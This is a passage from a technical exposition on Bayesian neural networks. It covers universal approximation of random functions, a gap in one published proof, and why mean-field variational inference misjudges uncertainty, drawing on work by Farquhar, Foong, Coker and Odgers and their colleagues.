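The guarantee covers the mean and variance at each input, but no other property of the random function. In this construction, the single number s₂ shifts the whole function, so the values at any two inputs where h is positive are almost perfectly correlated. In the dropout version, the distribution is not even approximately Gaussian at a single input. With a dropout probability of 5%, about 90.5% of draws are close to g(x), and the rest are close to g(x) ± 3.24√h(x).

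### Matching the whole distribution at each input

Farquhar and colleagues went beyond the mean and variance by using the inverse distribution function. Let F(y | x) be the probability that the target's output at x is at most y, and let Z be a standard Gaussian with distribution function Φ. Then Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1, and the number y that solves F(y | x) = Φ(Z) has the target's distribution at x, even if that distribution has several peaks. If the density is continuous and positive everywhere, y is a continuous function of Z and x, so a network can approximate it.

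The theorem concerns networks with two hidden layers. For d inputs, the first layer has at least d + 1 units, and the second is as wide as necessary. The theorem bounds the gap between the probability densities that the network and the target assign to each output at each input.

The theorem therefore covers only marginal distributions, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a result about distributions over functions. The construction can get the joint distributions badly wrong. For the random wave from the last section, it gives y = Z everywhere, which is the random horizontal line with the same marginal distributions as the wave.

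The published proof also has a gap. Its last step goes from the closeness of the two distribution functions to the closeness of their densities, but the theorem it cites gives the converse. For example, the distribution function y + sin(400πy)/(400π) on [0, 1] stays within 0.001 of the uniform one, but its density oscillates between 0 and 2. The argument still supports the claim that the distribution functions are close, which is enough for most purposes.

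### One random threshold for the whole second layer

The same network can match joint distributions if its fixed part approximates a better function of Z and x. Take ReLU units, and give the first hidden layer d + 1 of them. One unit has input weights close to 0 and a random threshold with mean 5 and variance 1. Its output is 5 + Z, except in about three draws in ten million, when the sum is negative. Each of the other d units passes on one input as x_i + B, where the constant B is large enough to keep the sum positive on the whole region. Unit j of the second layer then computes

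max(0, v_j(5 + Z) + Σ u_ji(x_i + B) + c_j), with i running from 1 to d.

The same Z enters every unit of the second layer, even though all the weights are independent. If the remaining weights were fixed, Z would serve as the single random input in the last section's derivation. The network could then come within ε of any random function with continuous draws, over the whole region at once, with probability close to 1.

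A Gaussian weight must have some variance, so the remaining weights can't be fixed exactly. But as in the box argument, there is an η such that changing each of them by at most η changes the output by at most ε, as long as Z stays in a bounded interval. If there are 10,000 of these weights and each has a standard deviation of η/5, all of them stay within η of their means in about 99.4% of draws.

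So two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights are enough to approximate any random function with continuous draws, including its joint distributions. With one hidden layer, each random threshold affects only its own unit, and the only random number that acts on the whole function is the constant b₀, which shifts it up or down.

Farquhar (2022) remarks in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that the original construction needs only one noise variable and a deterministic network. The rest of the proof deals with the small random errors in the other weights.

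### Does fitting find the good distribution?

A good mean-field Gaussian may exist without the fitting procedure choosing it. The usual procedure is variational inference, which adjusts the means and variances of a mean-field Gaussian q to maximize

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q, prior).

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for moving away from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s adds (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2 to the penalty.

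Constructions with tiny variances score badly on this scale. A weight with s = 0.001 lowers the score by 6.4 even if its mean is 0, so 10,000 of them lower it by 64,000. The log-likelihood would have to rise by that much to compensate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may score very poorly for this reason.

Foong and colleagues tested separately whether a suitable distribution over weights exists and whether variational inference selects it. To test existence, they adjusted the means and variances of the weights in networks with 50 units per layer to match a target variance function, without using the variational objective. Networks with one hidden layer could not produce the bulge in variance between two clusters of data, but networks with two could.

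To test selection, they ran variational inference on the two clusters in the plane already used to compare finite networks with the infinite-width limit. They compared the results with that limit and, for one and two hidden layers, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that draws weights from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Both references were much less certain between the clusters than at the data. Mean-field networks with one to ten hidden layers were often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat too uncertain at the data, and adding depth did not help.

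Foong and colleagues tested whether the optimizer had missed the good solution. They started a network with two hidden layers from weights that already matched the reference's mean and variance, then switched gradually to the variational objective and trained for another 100,000 steps. The uncertainty between the clusters disappeared again, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible.

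The missing uncertainty causes practical problems. In one experiment, a model started with five measurements of a ship's propulsion system, each with 14 inputs, and then selected 50 more from about 12,000, choosing those where its error bars were widest. The table gives the root-mean-square error afterwards. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Hidden layers | Infinite-width limit, chosen points | Infinite-width limit, random points | Mean-field, chosen points | Mean-field, random points |
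|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The mean-field network with one hidden layer never selected points from the clusters nearest the origin, where its predictions were confident even though it had seen no data there. It performed far worse when it selected its own training points than when they were selected at random.

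### Evidence in favour of depth

Farquhar and colleagues reply that these networks and data sets are small, and that people use mean-field inference mostly for large ones. Their own experiments are more favourable to it. For networks of about 1,000 weights, they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and fitted two Gaussians to one of its peaks, one with covariances and one without. Leaving out the covariances made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. In a test with one input and two clusters, for which they had tuned the balance between the prior and the data, a mean-field network with three hidden layers did become less certain between the clusters, though not as much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

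They compared published results for Gaussians with and without covariances on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The accuracies were nearly equal, and they call the other differences marginal. But in one of those differences, covariances more than halved the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. This was with SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. The gap fell from 0.046 to 0.020 for one architecture and from 0.057 to 0.028 for another.

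Farquhar's thesis argues that good mean-field approximations exist, but states that it neither proves nor demonstrates that variational inference finds them.

### Very wide networks can ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) considers networks of any fixed depth whose activation function is odd, like tanh, or odd apart from a constant, like the logistic function. It assumes a fixed data set, Gaussian noise, and prior weight variances that shrink with the width as in Neal's limit. The paper proves that, as the width grows, the mean-field Gaussian that optimizes the variational objective makes predictions that approach the prior's, apart from a constant shift if the output has its own threshold. The exact posterior instead approaches the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process.

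The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer of m units. In the paper's scaling, the average output is

(1/√m) Σ E[a_j] E[σ(w_j·x + b_j)].

Under the prior, both factors in every term are 0, because σ is odd. To fit the data, a unit has to move its output weight and its hidden weights, and both moves add to the penalty. The total penalty K of the best solution stays below a limit that doesn't depend on m, because the prior itself is always available at no penalty. The sum is therefore at most a constant times K, and the factor 1/√m sends the average output to zero. For one input, the bound is

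(2/3) K √((1 + x²)/m).

With K = 50 and a million units, the average output at x = 0 is at most 0.033. With 1,000 units the bound is about 1, which is too loose to be informative for data between −1 and 1, but in practice the average output gets close to zero at smaller widths than the bound implies. When Coker and colleagues fitted two observations, −1 and +1, networks with more than 1,000 units gave average predictions within about 0.01 of zero.

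The theorem does not apply to ReLU because ReLU's average under the prior is positive. If every output weight moves by c/√m, the total penalty is only c²/2, and the average output changes by c√((1 + x²)/(2π)). No other shape is available at a bounded penalty, because it would require moving the hidden weights as well, and the contribution from moving them shrinks like 1/√m. So for a fixed data set, the average of an extremely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer tends to a multiple of √(1 + x²), plus a constant.

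### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed the collapse when fitting networks with one hidden layer to 500 noisy values of sin(10x)x². Mean-field networks with logistic units reverted to the prior at 1,000 and 2,000 units. ReLU networks still fitted the data at 2,000 units, so they must approach their limit only at much greater widths.

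In their tests with 20 ReLU units per layer, the mean-field networks generally improved between one and six layers in both error and coverage, the share of true values inside the error bars. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not improve with depth, and its error bars were too narrow, possibly because the simulation had not explored the whole posterior. The comparison therefore shows how well each method predicts, but not how close the mean-field fit is to the exact posterior. With 200 ReLU units, neither method showed the expected rise in uncertainty in a part of the input range that they had left out of the data.

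*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model to explain why Foong and colleagues found approximations that were too confident between the clusters and too uncertain at the data. The model is linear regression, where the exact posterior and the best mean-field Gaussian both have formulas and have the same mean. The mean-field variance of each weight is the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry in the inverse of the exact covariance matrix.

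Suppose there are two weights with prior variance 1, and all the data lie along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Suppose also that the data reduce the exact posterior variance along the diagonal to 0.01. The variance across the diagonal stays at 1, because the data contain no information about that direction. The inverse variances are 100 and 1, which average 50.5, so the mean-field variance is 1/50.5 ≈ 0.02 in every direction. This is about twice the exact variance along the diagonal and about one fiftieth of the exact variance across it.

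The error at the data grows with the number of weights. With 1,024 weights and the data still on one diagonal, the average inverse variance is 1.1, so the mean-field variance is 0.91, barely below its prior value. The exact variance along the diagonal is still 0.01. Odgers and colleagues prove that for test inputs distributed like the training inputs, the mean-field variance is on average at least as large as the exact one.

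A network with fixed hidden weights is a linear regression on its hidden units, so the result applies directly to its output weights. With 16 fixed bell-shaped units, the mean-field error bars closely matched the exact ones. With 1,024 units, the exact error bars hardly changed, but the mean-field ones became far too wide.

A common remedy is to multiply all the variances by a "temperature" below 1. In the example with two weights, a temperature of about one half corrects the error along the diagonal and doubles the error across it. Odgers and colleagues tested networks with 500 bell-shaped units on real data sets and found that temperatures below 1 brought the predictions closest to the exact ones for inputs like the training data. Inputs outside that range needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

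There is less evidence for networks in which all the weights are random. Odgers and colleagues trained two mean-field networks on a sine wave, one with 16 units in each of its two hidden layers and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the larger network had much wider error bars where there were data. They did not compute the exact posterior for either network.
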